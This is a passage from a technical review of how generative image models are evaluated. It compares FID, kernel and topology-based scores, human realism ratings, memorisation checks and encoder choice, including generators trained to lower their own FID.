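Barannikov and colleagues generated 20,000 faces from each model at both levels and compared them with 20,000 real faces from FFHQ. MTop-Div(M, D) put the four sets in the same order as FID, which would happen by chance one time in 24. They also tried Geometry Score but gave up because it took too long.

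The agreement between MTop-Div(M, D) and FID is hard to explain. Truncation usually raises FID because the loss of variety outweighs the gain in image quality. If FID rose here, MTop-Div(M, D) rose too, even though this version of the score should mainly respond to unrealistic images. The truncated faces may have formed extra loops in pixel space for some other reason. The test doesn't separate truncation's effect on quality from its effect on variety, so the cause remains unclear.

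### Six generators and three encoders

The clearest disagreements come from *TopP&R*, which ranks six GANs trained on CIFAR-10. It computes FID and KID on Inception features only, and four other scores on features from Inception, VGG16 and SwAV. VGG16 is an older object-recognition network, and SwAV learned from images without labels. For precision and recall, density and coverage, and TopP&R, the ranking uses the F1-score, which combines fidelity and diversity into one number.

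The first row of the table lists the FID values, and the other rows list ranks. Where there are three ranks, they are for Inception, VGG16 and SwAV, in that order.

| Score | StyleGAN2 | ReACGAN | BigGAN | PDGAN | ACGAN | WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FID value** | 3.78 | 3.87 | 4.16 | 31.54 | 33.39 | 107.68 |
| **KID** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **TopP&R** | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 3, 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5 | 6, 6, 6 |
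| **Precision and recall** | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 3, 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 6 | 6, 6, 5 |
| **Density and coverage** | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 3 | 1, 4, 2 | 4, 2, 4 | 5, 5, 5 | 6, 6, 6 |
| **MTop-Div** | 3, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3 | 1, 5, 2 | 4, 2, 4 | 5, 1, 5 | 6, 6, 6 |

On Inception features, all six scores rank PDGAN fourth, ACGAN fifth and WGAN-GP last. The rankings differ only in the top three, whose FIDs lie within 0.4 of one another. MTop-Div ranks BigGAN first, as does density and coverage, while FID ranks it third. With generators this close, it is difficult to call any of these orders wrong.

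The VGG16 result is much more serious, because MTop-Div ranks ACGAN first even though ACGAN's FID is nearly nine times StyleGAN2's. Changing the encoder from Inception to VGG16 reverses MTop-Div's order for the first five generators. This order is based on the scores, because the paper's printed ranks swap StyleGAN2 and ReACGAN, which are almost tied. Four of the five VGG16 scores lie within 11% of one another, so part of the reversal may be noise, but BigGAN's score is clearly worse than the rest.

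MTop-Div was designed for pixels, but this test used it on features. If a weak generator's VGG16 features are unusually alike, its score could fall for the same reason as with the damaged faces in the same paper. But MTop-Div on SwAV features ranks the generators in the same order as KID on Inception features, so using features doesn't always cause problems.

*TopP&R* measures how stable each score's ranking is across encoders by the *mean Hamming distance*, which is the number of generators whose rank changes between two encoders, averaged over the three pairs of encoders. The paper reports 1.33 for TopP&R, 2.66 for precision and recall, 3.0 for density and coverage, and 3.33 for MTop-Div. The ranks in its table give 3.33 for density and coverage and 4.0 for MTop-Div, but the order of the four scores is the same.

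The measure counts a swap between neighbours the same as a swap between first and last place, so it understates how badly MTop-Div's ranking changed. The only change in TopP&R's ranking is a swap of ReACGAN and BigGAN, and FID and KID also disagree on the order of those two.

A stable ranking may also be inaccurate. Encoders respond to different properties of images, so a good score may correctly rank generators differently when the encoder changes. The paper justifies its criterion by arguing that years of work on lowering FID have produced better generators, so FID's ranking should be roughly right and should stay the same across encoders. On that assumption, the experiment can show that TopP&R resembles FID, but not that it is better. The paper didn't compute FID on VGG16 or SwAV, so we can't tell whether FID would have been as stable as TopP&R.

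### Collapse during training

A score computed at regular intervals during training can show when a generator stops improving or collapses. Khrulkov and Oseledets tested this with two DCGANs, an early convolutional design, each trained for 25 epochs on CelebA faces. One used the default settings. They deliberately weakened the other's generator by giving it only 8 random inputs and 4 filters in each convolutional layer, while keeping its discriminator at normal strength. With 8 inputs, the weak generator's images can vary in at most 8 independent directions, however long it trains.

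The normal generator's Geometry Score fell quickly and ended at 0.014. The weak generator's score stayed high. The most common loop count in its images was zero, which suggested that the images were identical or varied very little, and Khrulkov and Oseledets confirmed this by looking at them. The Inception Score didn't show the same difference between the two generators.

The Inception Score is a weak baseline for face generators because it rewards a wide range of ImageNet objects, which a face dataset lacks. Horak and colleagues found the same weakness when they trained a WGAN-GP on CelebA for 200 epochs. The Inception Score got worse during the first 20 epochs, while the faces were improving, and then stopped distinguishing between stages. Topology Distance fell as the faces improved. Khrulkov and Oseledets didn't compute FID for their two DCGANs, one of which was so weak that FID would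 probably have detected it too.

Horak and colleagues included FID in a wider comparison. They trained WGAN-GPs on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA and computed five scores every four epochs, each averaged over ten groups of 500 images. Judging the curves by eye, they concluded that Topology Distance followed image quality better than Geometry Score and the Inception Score, and about as well as FID and KID. Notably, they claimed no advantage over FID, even though they invented Topology Distance and the judgement was visual. Their earlier result that features work better than pixels also came from training runs like these.

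*Training dynamics of GANs through the lens of persistent homology* (Corradini, Cullen and colleagues, October 2025) studied collapse in more detail. They trained four GAN designs for up to 400 epochs on small sets of images: the digit 3, the digits 3 and 7, cats, cats and horses, and faces. At each epoch they computed FID and compared the barcodes of the real and generated images, using the 2-Wasserstein distance separately for clusters, loops and cavities. The distance between the cluster bars, W₀, changed the most. It closely resembles Topology Distance, except that bars may remain unmatched. They used the output of the generator's last layer, with no separate encoder.

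In the clearest case, a DCGAN improved steadily at drawing 3s for over 300 epochs. W₀ then jumped and stayed high, and from about that point the generator produced only one kind of image. Both the jump and the plateau follow from the formula. With 100 images, each set has 99 finite cluster bars. If all the real bars have length ℓ and the generated images become identical, each real bar has no match and contributes a distance of ℓ/√2. W₀ is then √(99/2) × ℓ, or about 7ℓ. It stays at that value whichever image the generator repeats, because the generated bars all have zero length.

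The study by Corradini and colleagues concludes that W₀ identifies mode collapse clearly and that FID isn't informative enough. The evidence is better for the first claim. In a run with 3s and 7s, the DCGAN collapsed repeatedly from around epoch 210, and W₀ showed each change. But the study also describes anomalies in the FID curve that reflect the same pattern.

Their best examples against FID are slower failures. A convolutional WGAN-GP trained on cats seemed to settle after a few epochs according to FID, but the barcodes kept changing and the images remained poor. A WGAN-GP trained on faces had a falling FID but still drew unrealistic faces, and its W₀ never approached zero. A flat or falling FID curve therefore isn't enough to establish good training. The level of FID also matters, since a curve can flatten at a very high value.

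The method of choosing the 100 images could also hide a collapse. Corradini and colleagues selected them one at a time, always taking the image farthest from those already chosen. Suppose a generator produces 6,000 images, of which 99% are the same image of a 3 and the other 60 are varied. The method would choose nearly all of the varied images first, and the barcode would make the generator's output look much more varied than it is. Khrulkov and Oseledets chose landmarks at random to avoid favouring outliers.

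### X-rays and chairs

Barannikov and colleagues trained an ACGAN on chest X-rays of healthy people and people with COVID-19. Every ten epochs, they scored the generated COVID-positive images with MTop-Div, FID and a discriminative score. The *discriminative score* is the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell real images from generated ones, minus 0.5, so it is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 0.5 if it is always right. It correlated more strongly with MTop-Div(D, M) (0.75) than with FID (0.66).

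This is a small difference for a single training run. Even with 40 independent checkpoints, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.66 would be about 0.44 to 0.81, and checkpoints from one run are not independent, because each one is trained further from the one before. Once the classifier is always right, it also can't distinguish degrees of failure.

The paper also reports that, by FID, real COVID-positive X-rays were closer to real COVID-negative ones than to generated COVID-positive ones. It calls this counterintuitive and suggests that FID is too sensitive to texture. But FID may have correctly measured a different kind of similarity, since the two real sets share the appearance of genuine X-rays, while the generated set shares only the diagnosis with the real COVID-positive set. FID might suit a hospital that wants realistic training images, but one that wants images showing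 the signs of disease might prefer MTop-Div.

The training curve that best supports MTop-Div comes from 3D shapes, where FID isn't available. The same researchers trained a GAN for 1,000 epochs on 6,778 3D models of chairs. Three standard scores for 3D shapes improved steadily. MTop-Div peaked at epoch 50, when the generated chairs suddenly spread over a much larger region than the real ones, and was still higher at the end of training than at epoch 1. A simple classifier then told real chairs from generated ones with 98% accuracy, which supports the final generator's poor MTop-Div score.

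### Training on the Fréchet distance

Every generator compared so far in this section is a GAN, although Dmitriev and colleagues tested NTD on ten families of generators. A new kind of training has since made FID harder to interpret for the latest generators.

Every term in the Fréchet formula is differentiable, so one can in principle train a generator to lower its FID. The obstacle was that a reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, while a training step usually handles between 64 and about 1,000. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng et al., 2026) confirmed that training on the FID of single batches makes generators worse.

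Sampling bias may be one reason. The tests on damaged image sets showed that FID computed from too few images falls when the generated cloud contracts slightly. By the approximate formula given there, the score is lowest when the cloud shrinks by a fraction FID(1)/(2T), where FID(1) is the score without contraction and T is the total variance of the real features. If T is about 190 and FID(1) is about 60, which is typical for about 500 real images, a perfect generator could lower its score by reducing its spread by about 16%.

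Yang and colleagues' method, *FD-loss*, separates the number of images used for the score from the number used for each adjustment. It keeps the features of recent images, for example the last 50,000, in a queue. At each step it adds a new batch, computes the Fréchet distance using the whole queue, and adjusts the generator only through the new images. A second version replaces the queue with running averages of the features and their products. Training starts from a finished generator and uses nothing from the real images except the mean and covariance of their features.

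The best resulting generator has an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet and produces each image in one step. Real images from the ImageNet validation set have an FID of 1.68. The generated images are still easy to tell from real ones, so their lower FID doesn't mean they are more realistic.

The best generators have FIDs between 0.72 and 0.79. Chen and colleagues found that sampling bias adds about 0.63 to the FID of ImageNet generators when it is estimated from 50,000 images. If the bias is similar here, the true FIDs are only about 0.1, and the differences between these generators are too small to rank them without very careful estimation.

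FD-loss matches only means and covariances, yet it also turned a generator that normally needs many steps into a one-step generator, lowering its one-step FID from about 300 to 0.72. By contrast, the noise images in *What FID Hides* approached the same kind of target without becoming recognisable. The results probably differ because FD-loss started from a trained generator, which already contains a lot of information about natural images, while the noise images were made by adjusting pixels directly. Images with a low Fréchet distance can therefore look like photographs or like static, depending on how they were made.

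### Encoders left out of training

Yang and colleagues propose a ratio that is easier to compare between encoders. It divides the Fréchet distance between the generated images and the training set by the distance between the validation images and the training set. A ratio of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training set as new real photographs. Yang and colleagues average this ratio over six encoders.

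*AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains generators with FD-loss on Inception, SigLIP and MAE features, then checks how they score on three encoders not used in training: ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. The paper reports the average score over all six encoders and over the three held-out ones, so the average over the three training encoders can be calculated. JiT-B and JiT-H are a small and a large version of a multi-step generator. BAR-L and REPA-E are generators that were not trained with FD-loss.

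| Images | FID | Average ratio, three training encoders | Average ratio, three other encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real validation images** | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **REPA-E** | 1.17 | 2.75 | 3.33 |
| **BAR-L** | 1.01 | 3.79 | 3.35 |
| **JiT-B, original** | 3.71 | 16.24 | 15.06 |
| **JiT-B with FD-loss** | 1.00 | 2.61 | 8.45 |
| **JiT-B with AdvFD** | 0.79 | 1.81 | 6.03 |
| **JiT-H, original** | 1.97 | 6.25 | 9.07 |
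| **JiT-H with FD-loss** | 0.75 | 0.86 | 4.44 |
| **JiT-H with AdvFD** | 0.72 | 0.67 | 2.93 |

FD-loss does improve JiT-B, whose ratio falls by 44% on encoders left out of training. But the ratio falls by 84% on the training encoders, so scores from those encoders exaggerate the progress. This changes rankings, as JiT-B with FD-loss and BAR-L are practically tied on FID, at 1.00 and 1.01, but JiT-B's ratio is two and a half times BAR-L's on the encoders left out of training. JiT-H with FD-loss is closer to the training set than real photographs are on the training encoders, but more than four times as far away as they are on the others.

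Gao and colleagues call the underlying problem *Fréchet hacking*. In one experiment, they trained JiT-B on Inception features alone. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4%, while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. In another, they left a finished generator unchanged and learned a single noise pattern to add to its images. The pattern was clearly visible, yet it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

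The proposed remedy, *AdvFD*, adds a fourth training encoder, which keeps learning while the other three stay fixed. This encoder learns features that increase the Fréchet distance between real and generated images, and the generator then learns to reduce that distance, much as in a GAN. The encoder could increase the distance without finding any new difference between the images, because multiplying all its features by a constant c multiplies the distance by c². To prevent this, AdvFD rescales the features so that those of real images always have a variance of about 1 in every direction. Without this step, JiT-B's FID rose to 10.69.

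AdvFD improved both JiT generators on the encoders left out of training, but it didn't close the gap. The main comparisons use only Fréchet distances, so they can't detect errors that leave the mean and covariance unchanged in all six feature spaces. A topology-based score would use the features differently, but it would also need an encoder left out of training, since Topology Distance on Inception features can't detect an error that Inception discards.

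Measuring on pixels would not solve everything either. Adding the same noise pattern to every image only shifts the pixel cloud, except where pixels reach minimum or maximum brightness, so Geometry Score would stay the same. It would miss visible damage, though that is better than rewarding the noise, as FID did. MTop-Div could respond to the shift, but a small shift might have little effect.

Any such advantage also depends on nobody using NTD as a training objective. NTD is differentiable, and other researchers already use persistent homology as a training penalty. A generator trained to lower NTD could learn to exploit what the score fails to measure, just as these generators did with FID.

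## Human ratings, memorised images and the choice of features

Two scores can agree without either matching what people see. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) tested scores against human perception by asking 1,036 paid participants to tell real images from generated ones. They collected 207,000 answers about 41 generators, 13 trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on FFHQ faces and 8 on LSUN-Bedroom. The generators all date from 2023 or earlier, so their ranking is out of date, but researchers still use the answers to test new scores.

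### Real or generated?

Each participant saw images from one generator, mixed with an equal number of real training images. After 40 practice images, they judged 200 more with no time limit and learned the correct answer after each one. At least 25 people rated each generator. The *human error rate* is the share of wrong answers, so 50% would mean people were only guessing.

On ImageNet, FID rankings differed sharply from the participants' judgements. StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, had the second-best FID of the eleven generators (2.91), but participants had the lowest error rate when telling its images from real ones (15%). Their error rate was highest (33%) for DiT-XL-2 with strong guidance, a diffusion model that had the worst FID (17.2). On bedrooms, the error rate was 14% for a GAN with an FID of 2.2 and 27% for a diffusion model with an FID of 5.2. Stein and colleagues concluded that diffusion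 models made the most realistic images on every dataset except faces, and that FID was unfair to them.

The guided DiT's poor FID was partly justified, though, because *guidance* pushes each image towards typical examples of its class, which reduces variety. Stein and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, roughly the number of clearly different images in a set. On DINOv2 features, 100 training images from one class scored 15.9 on average, ordinary DiT images 14.2 and guided ones 5.6. This loss of variety within a class is called intra-mode collapse, and participants who judged one image at a time could not notice it. The Vendi score also failed to show it when computed on Inception features over all classes together, and was higher for the guided version (130) than for the ordinary one (89).

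The human error rate therefore measures only fidelity. Stein and colleagues found that lost variety couldn't explain all of its disagreement with FID. GigaGAN, for example, had less variety within classes than most of the diffusion models but a better FID. The published figures for the eleven ImageNet generators support this. The correlation between FID and error rate is 0.37, or about zero without the guided DiT, while a good distance should have one near −1.

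### From Inception to DINOv2

The same study recomputed the scores with eight other encoders and recommended replacing Inception with DINOv2. Many researchers followed this advice. For instance, *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) reports a DINOv2 distance alongside FID because the DINOv2 distance agrees better with human judgement.

Ristori, Bindini and colleagues revisited the human data in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (October 2026). The table gives correlations with the human error rate, where −1 is ideal. The kernel distance is KID's formula applied to each encoder's features.

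| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | LSUN-Bedroom | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fréchet distance, Inception (FID)** | −0.96 | 0.37 | −0.15 | −0.61 |
| **Kernel distance, Inception (KID)** | −0.95 | 0.47 | −0.02 | −0.60 |
| **Fréchet distance, DINOv2** | −0.98 | −0.76 | −0.93 | −0.50 |
| **Kernel distance, DINOv2** | −0.96 | −0.78 | −0.92 | −0.47 |
| **CMMD (CLIP features)** | −0.96 | −0.67 | −0.98 | −0.20 |

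The choice of encoder matters far more here than the choice between a Fréchet and a kernel distance. DINOv2 is a large improvement for ImageNet and bedrooms, but not for faces. With nine face generators, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.67 to be statistically significant, and none of the face correlations is. FID's correlation of −0.61 would also fall to about −0.24 without one very poor generator.

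Ristori and colleagues propose a score that uses no pretrained encoder. For each generator, they train a new classifier to tell its images from real ones, then combine the classifier's accuracy with a measure of how strongly individual pixels influence its decisions. The score reaches −0.90 on faces, but −0.77 on CIFAR-10 and −0.69 on ImageNet, where it is weaker than the DINOv2 distance.

Results from newer generators confirm the case against relying on FID. Yang and colleagues' best generator has an FID of 0.77, less than half the 1.68 of real validation photographs, but people who compared pairs of images in their study still preferred the photographs.

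DINOv2 distances are open to the same abuse. When Yang and colleagues trained a generator to lower its DINOv2 distance, that distance fell by 79%, but the distance on SigLIP features fell by only 45%. The DINOv2 distance can also favour a generator that was not directly trained to lower it. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports that its method had the best DINOv2 distance in all nine comparisons and the best CMMD in eight. In the remaining comparison, the generator involved works in a space built on DINOv2 features, and the paper treats CMMD as the more independent score there.

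### No topology-based score among the 17

None of the 17 metrics that Stein and colleagues tested compares clusters, loops or gaps, and Ristori and colleagues didn't add one that does. So we can't tell from either study whether Topology Distance or MTop-Div agrees with people better than a Fréchet distance does on the same features. Stein and colleagues released the images and the answers, so someone could run the comparison without recruiting new raters.

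The evidence in the papers that introduced topology-based scores is much weaker. Khrulkov and Oseledets don't claim that Geometry Score matches human judgement. Horak and colleagues suggest that Topology Distance does, but they infer this from the three sets of damaged faces rather than from new ratings.

Even a high correlation with the error rate does not necessarily show that a score measures realism. On DINOv2 features, recall has a correlation of 0.94 with the error rate on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on bedrooms, although recall is meant to measure diversity. Better generators tend to produce images that are both more realistic and more diverse, so a diversity score can also correlate with realism.

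Precision is meant to measure fidelity, but on CIFAR-10 its correlation with human ratings was −0.71. ResFlow, whose images fooled people only 9% of the time, had a precision of 0.87, while LSGM, whose images fooled people 44% of the time, had a precision of 0.74. The likely reason is the high-dimensional effect seen in the toy test with two spheres. A topology-based fidelity score computed on the same features might have a similar problem.

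### Detecting copies of training images

A generator could also get a good score by memorising training images. *The Fault in Our Metrics* computed the FID of real ImageNet training images against the full training set of about 1.2 million. A random 10,000 images scored 4.13, and 50,000 scored 0.85. A generator that only reproduced those 50,000 images would therefore appear better than real validation photographs.

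Stein and colleagues searched directly for copies of training images. For each generated image, they found the nearest training image in pixel space and divided the distance by that training image's average distance to its own nearest neighbours. A very low ratio suggests a copy. Most of the CIFAR-10 generators had produced exact copies. They found no conclusive pixel-level copies on the other three datasets, though some generated ImageNet and bedroom images closely reproduced a training image's content. Because the threshold has to be tuned by hand for each dataset, they don't recommend the method for ranking generators.

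They then tested three automatic metrics:

- **AuthPct** is the share of generated images that are not suspiciously close to a training image. An image is suspicious if it is closer to its nearest training image than that training image is to any other.
- **C_T** tests whether generated images lie closer to the training images than held-out real images do. A strongly negative value indicates copying.
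- **FLS-POG** places a Gaussian on each generated image and gives the percentage that fit the training images better than the held-out ones.

In a controlled test, a face generator reconstructed its training images more and more faithfully. AuthPct fell from nearly 100% to 20% and C_T became strongly negative, as they should, but FLS-POG hardly changed.

The metrics did worse when the generators could have faults other than copying. Stein and colleagues drew 1,000 training points from five Gaussian modes in the plane and built several artificial generators, five of which appear in the table.

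| Artificial generator | AuthPct | C_T | FLS-POG |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New points from the true distribution** | 41.2 | −0.23 | 60.1 |
| **Only the five mode centres** | 20.0 | −16.14 | 60.0 |
| **Copies of training points** | 0.0 | −25.26 | 89.7 |
| **Modes 1.5 times too wide** | 46.6 | 7.16 | 59.0 |
| **Modes 4.5 times too wide** | 77.3 | 18.42 | 55.2 |

C_T wrongly indicates copying when a generator has collapsed without copying. Unrealistic points raise AuthPct, which can offset the drop caused by copying. If half of a generator's output were copies and the other half came from the widest modes, its AuthPct would be about 39, close to the 41 of a perfect generator. FLS-POG identifies the copies in this example, but it failed to track the amount of copying by actual generators trained on CIFAR-10.

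A further check on those generators replaced the training set with the test set, which they could not have memorised. AuthPct and C_T hardly changed, so they must have been measuring mainly something other than memorisation. Stein and colleagues conclude that no existing metric reliably separates memorisation from underfitting or lost variety. Swapping the roles of the training and generated images in C_T stopped collapse from triggering a false alarm, but the score still didn't correlate well with the measured share of copies.

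Comparing shapes doesn't obviously help, because Geometry Score, Topology Distance and IMD use no distances between generated and training images and so can't directly detect a copy. Topology Distance could detect repeats, since two copies of the same training image add a link of length zero. But if a generator replays 50,000 training images at random, a sample of 500 contains only two or three repeats. A sample of 50,000 would contain about 37% repeats, enough to stand out, but collapse also shortens links, so the score, like C_T, would not distinguish copying from collapse.

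MTop-Div compares the two clouds, so if the generator copies training images, the score should in principle be lower against those images than against held-out ones. But its default sample is 10,000 images, so with a training set of 50,000, four in five copies would have no original in the sample. A collapsed generator can also score low, because a few repeated images form few loops. Listing the closest pairs of images seems a better use of the distances than turning them into a barcode.

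### What recognition features leave out

A network trained to recognise objects should give a sharp photograph of a dog and a slightly blurred one the same label, so its training encourages it to discard differences in sharpness, texture and lighting that don't help tell classes apart. Many networks trained without labels learn to match altered versions of the same image, which has a similar effect. Pooling loses more detail by averaging the features over all positions, so a small garbled patch changes the result only slightly.

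Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, make this argument with information theory. When an encoder computes features from an image, the features can't contain more information about the image's quality than the image itself does. This is true of any encoder, including their own, so it doesn't by itself show how much information a particular encoder loses.

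Their proposal, published in March 2026, uses a network called TiTok that learns to compress images and rebuild them. Rebuilding requires some texture and sharpness, so the codes should retain more of both. TiTok turns each image into 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096. The *Codebook Histogram Distance* (CHD) counts how often each code occurs in the real and generated sets. With h and h′ for the two lists of frequencies, it computes

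(1/√2) ‖√h − √h′‖

which is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 if the sets share no codes. CHD averages this with the same calculation for pairs of neighbouring codes. It settles with about 1,000 images, while FID needs over 10,000.

Jia and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings on two image collections, HPDv3 (nine generators plus real images) and AGIQA (six generators). The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is ideal. The printed AGIQA correlations don't match the printed scores, so the last column gives correlations recalculated from those scores.

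| Score | HPDv3 | AGIQA, as printed | AGIQA, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FID** | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| **KID** | 0.52 | 0.49 | −0.14 |
| **Fréchet distance, CLIP** | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| **Fréchet distance, DINOv2** | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| **CMMD** | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| **CHD** | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

CHD comes first in every column, but with six or ten sources a few swaps in the ranking can change a correlation a lot, and the comparison comes from CHD's inventors. The comparison still adds to the evidence that DINOv2 is better than Inception, though the advantage is small on AGIQA.

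CHD's success probably comes from its codes rather than from a richer way of comparing them. When Jia and colleagues replaced TiTok with an older compression network, VQGAN, the error in predicting human ratings on HPDv3 rose from 0.017 to 0.123, whereas replacing the distance formula raised it to 0.029 at most. The first part of CHD uses only the average frequency of each code and ignores which codes occur together in an image, so a generator that dropped some kinds of image but kept the overall code frequencies could still get a good score.

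### Six encoders for pathology

The choice of encoder has practical consequences in medicine, where researchers often replace Inception with a network trained on tissue images. *HistoFID* (Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues, July 2026) compared Inception with five such networks on small square tiles cut from microscope slides of breast tissue.

They first measured the Fréchet distance between two halves of the same collection, with 25,000 tiles in each. For the same tiles, it ranged from 5.9 to 175.2 depending on the encoder. To make the encoders comparable, they divided each encoder's other distances by its baseline. The last three columns of the table give these ratios for the collection against a public archive and against the output of two generators, PixCell-256 and CytoSyn.

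| Encoder | Distance between halves | Public archive | PixCell-256 | CytoSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phikon-v2** | 5.9 | 16.6 | 2.97 | 2.89 |
| **Inception-v3** | 8.5 | 16.3 | 1.96 | 2.14 |
| **CONCH** | 14.7 | 17.4 | 2.52 | 1.42 |
| **UNI2-h** | 35.9 | 7.8 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| **Prov-GigaPath** | 123.7 | 7.3 | 1.59 | 1.44 |
| **Virchow2** | 175.2 | 7.6 | 1.65 | 1.49 |

The ratios are much closer together than the raw distances, but the ranking still depends on the encoder, as it did in the *TopP&R* experiment. PixCell-256 scores better with Inception, while CytoSyn scores better with the other five encoders, by a wide margin with some and only narrowly with Phikon-v2. The ratios also depend on the number of tiles. Bhat and colleagues attribute the baseline to sampling error, which roughly halves when the number of tiles doubles. Doubling the tiles would therefore nearly double the ratio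 for a large, genuine difference.

The encoders also differed in how strongly they responded to some kinds of damage. For each encoder, Bhat and colleagues scaled the effects so that the most disruptive of 25 changes scored 1. Strong blur scored 0.42 with Inception but only 0.03 with Phikon-v2 and Virchow2. A colour shift never scored above 0.11, while salt-and-pepper noise scored 1 for five of the six encoders. Recognition features therefore do not ignore all fine detail, since they can respond weakly to blur and still respond strongly to noise. This fits FID's large response to barely visible noise in earlier tests.

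Two pathologists ranked altered versions of tissue images by their similarity to an original. Their rankings agreed almost equally well with those from Inception, Phikon-v2 and Virchow2, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.96. The test used stain changes, loss of focus and compression, not generated tissue, so it doesn't show which encoder ranked the generators correctly. Several of the researchers work for Turocrates.ai, whose image-compression product the study also tests.

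### Topology on features and on pixels

A topology-based score computed on features has most of these problems, including lost texture and rankings that may change with the encoder. Its scale also changes with the encoder, because Topology Distance grows in proportion to distances between features, while the Fréchet distance grows with their square. If the thirtyfold range in the pathology study were entirely due to scale, Topology Distance would vary by a factor of about 5.5. Dividing Topology Distance by its value for two halves of the real data would cancel that factor, but rankings could still differ between encoders.

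Scores computed on pixels require no choice of encoder and discard no texture before the comparison. They are also harder to bias by training a generator on a popular encoder. But they are sensitive to small, harmless shifts, and neither human study tested whether they agree with people's judgements. Pixel comparisons are good at revealing exact copies of training images, as on CIFAR-10, but they could miss a training photograph redrawn with small changes in position. A good encoder might still place those two images close together.

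Bhat and colleagues also built two collections of slides with the same overall mix of two tissue types. In one, each slide contained a single type, and in the other, every slide contained both. The Fréchet distance between the pooled tiles was only 0.026, but it rose to 8.36 when a network called CHIEF first summarised each slide as one point. A barcode of the pooled tiles would not show the difference either, because pooling discards which tiles belong together, whether they are compared as pixels or as features.
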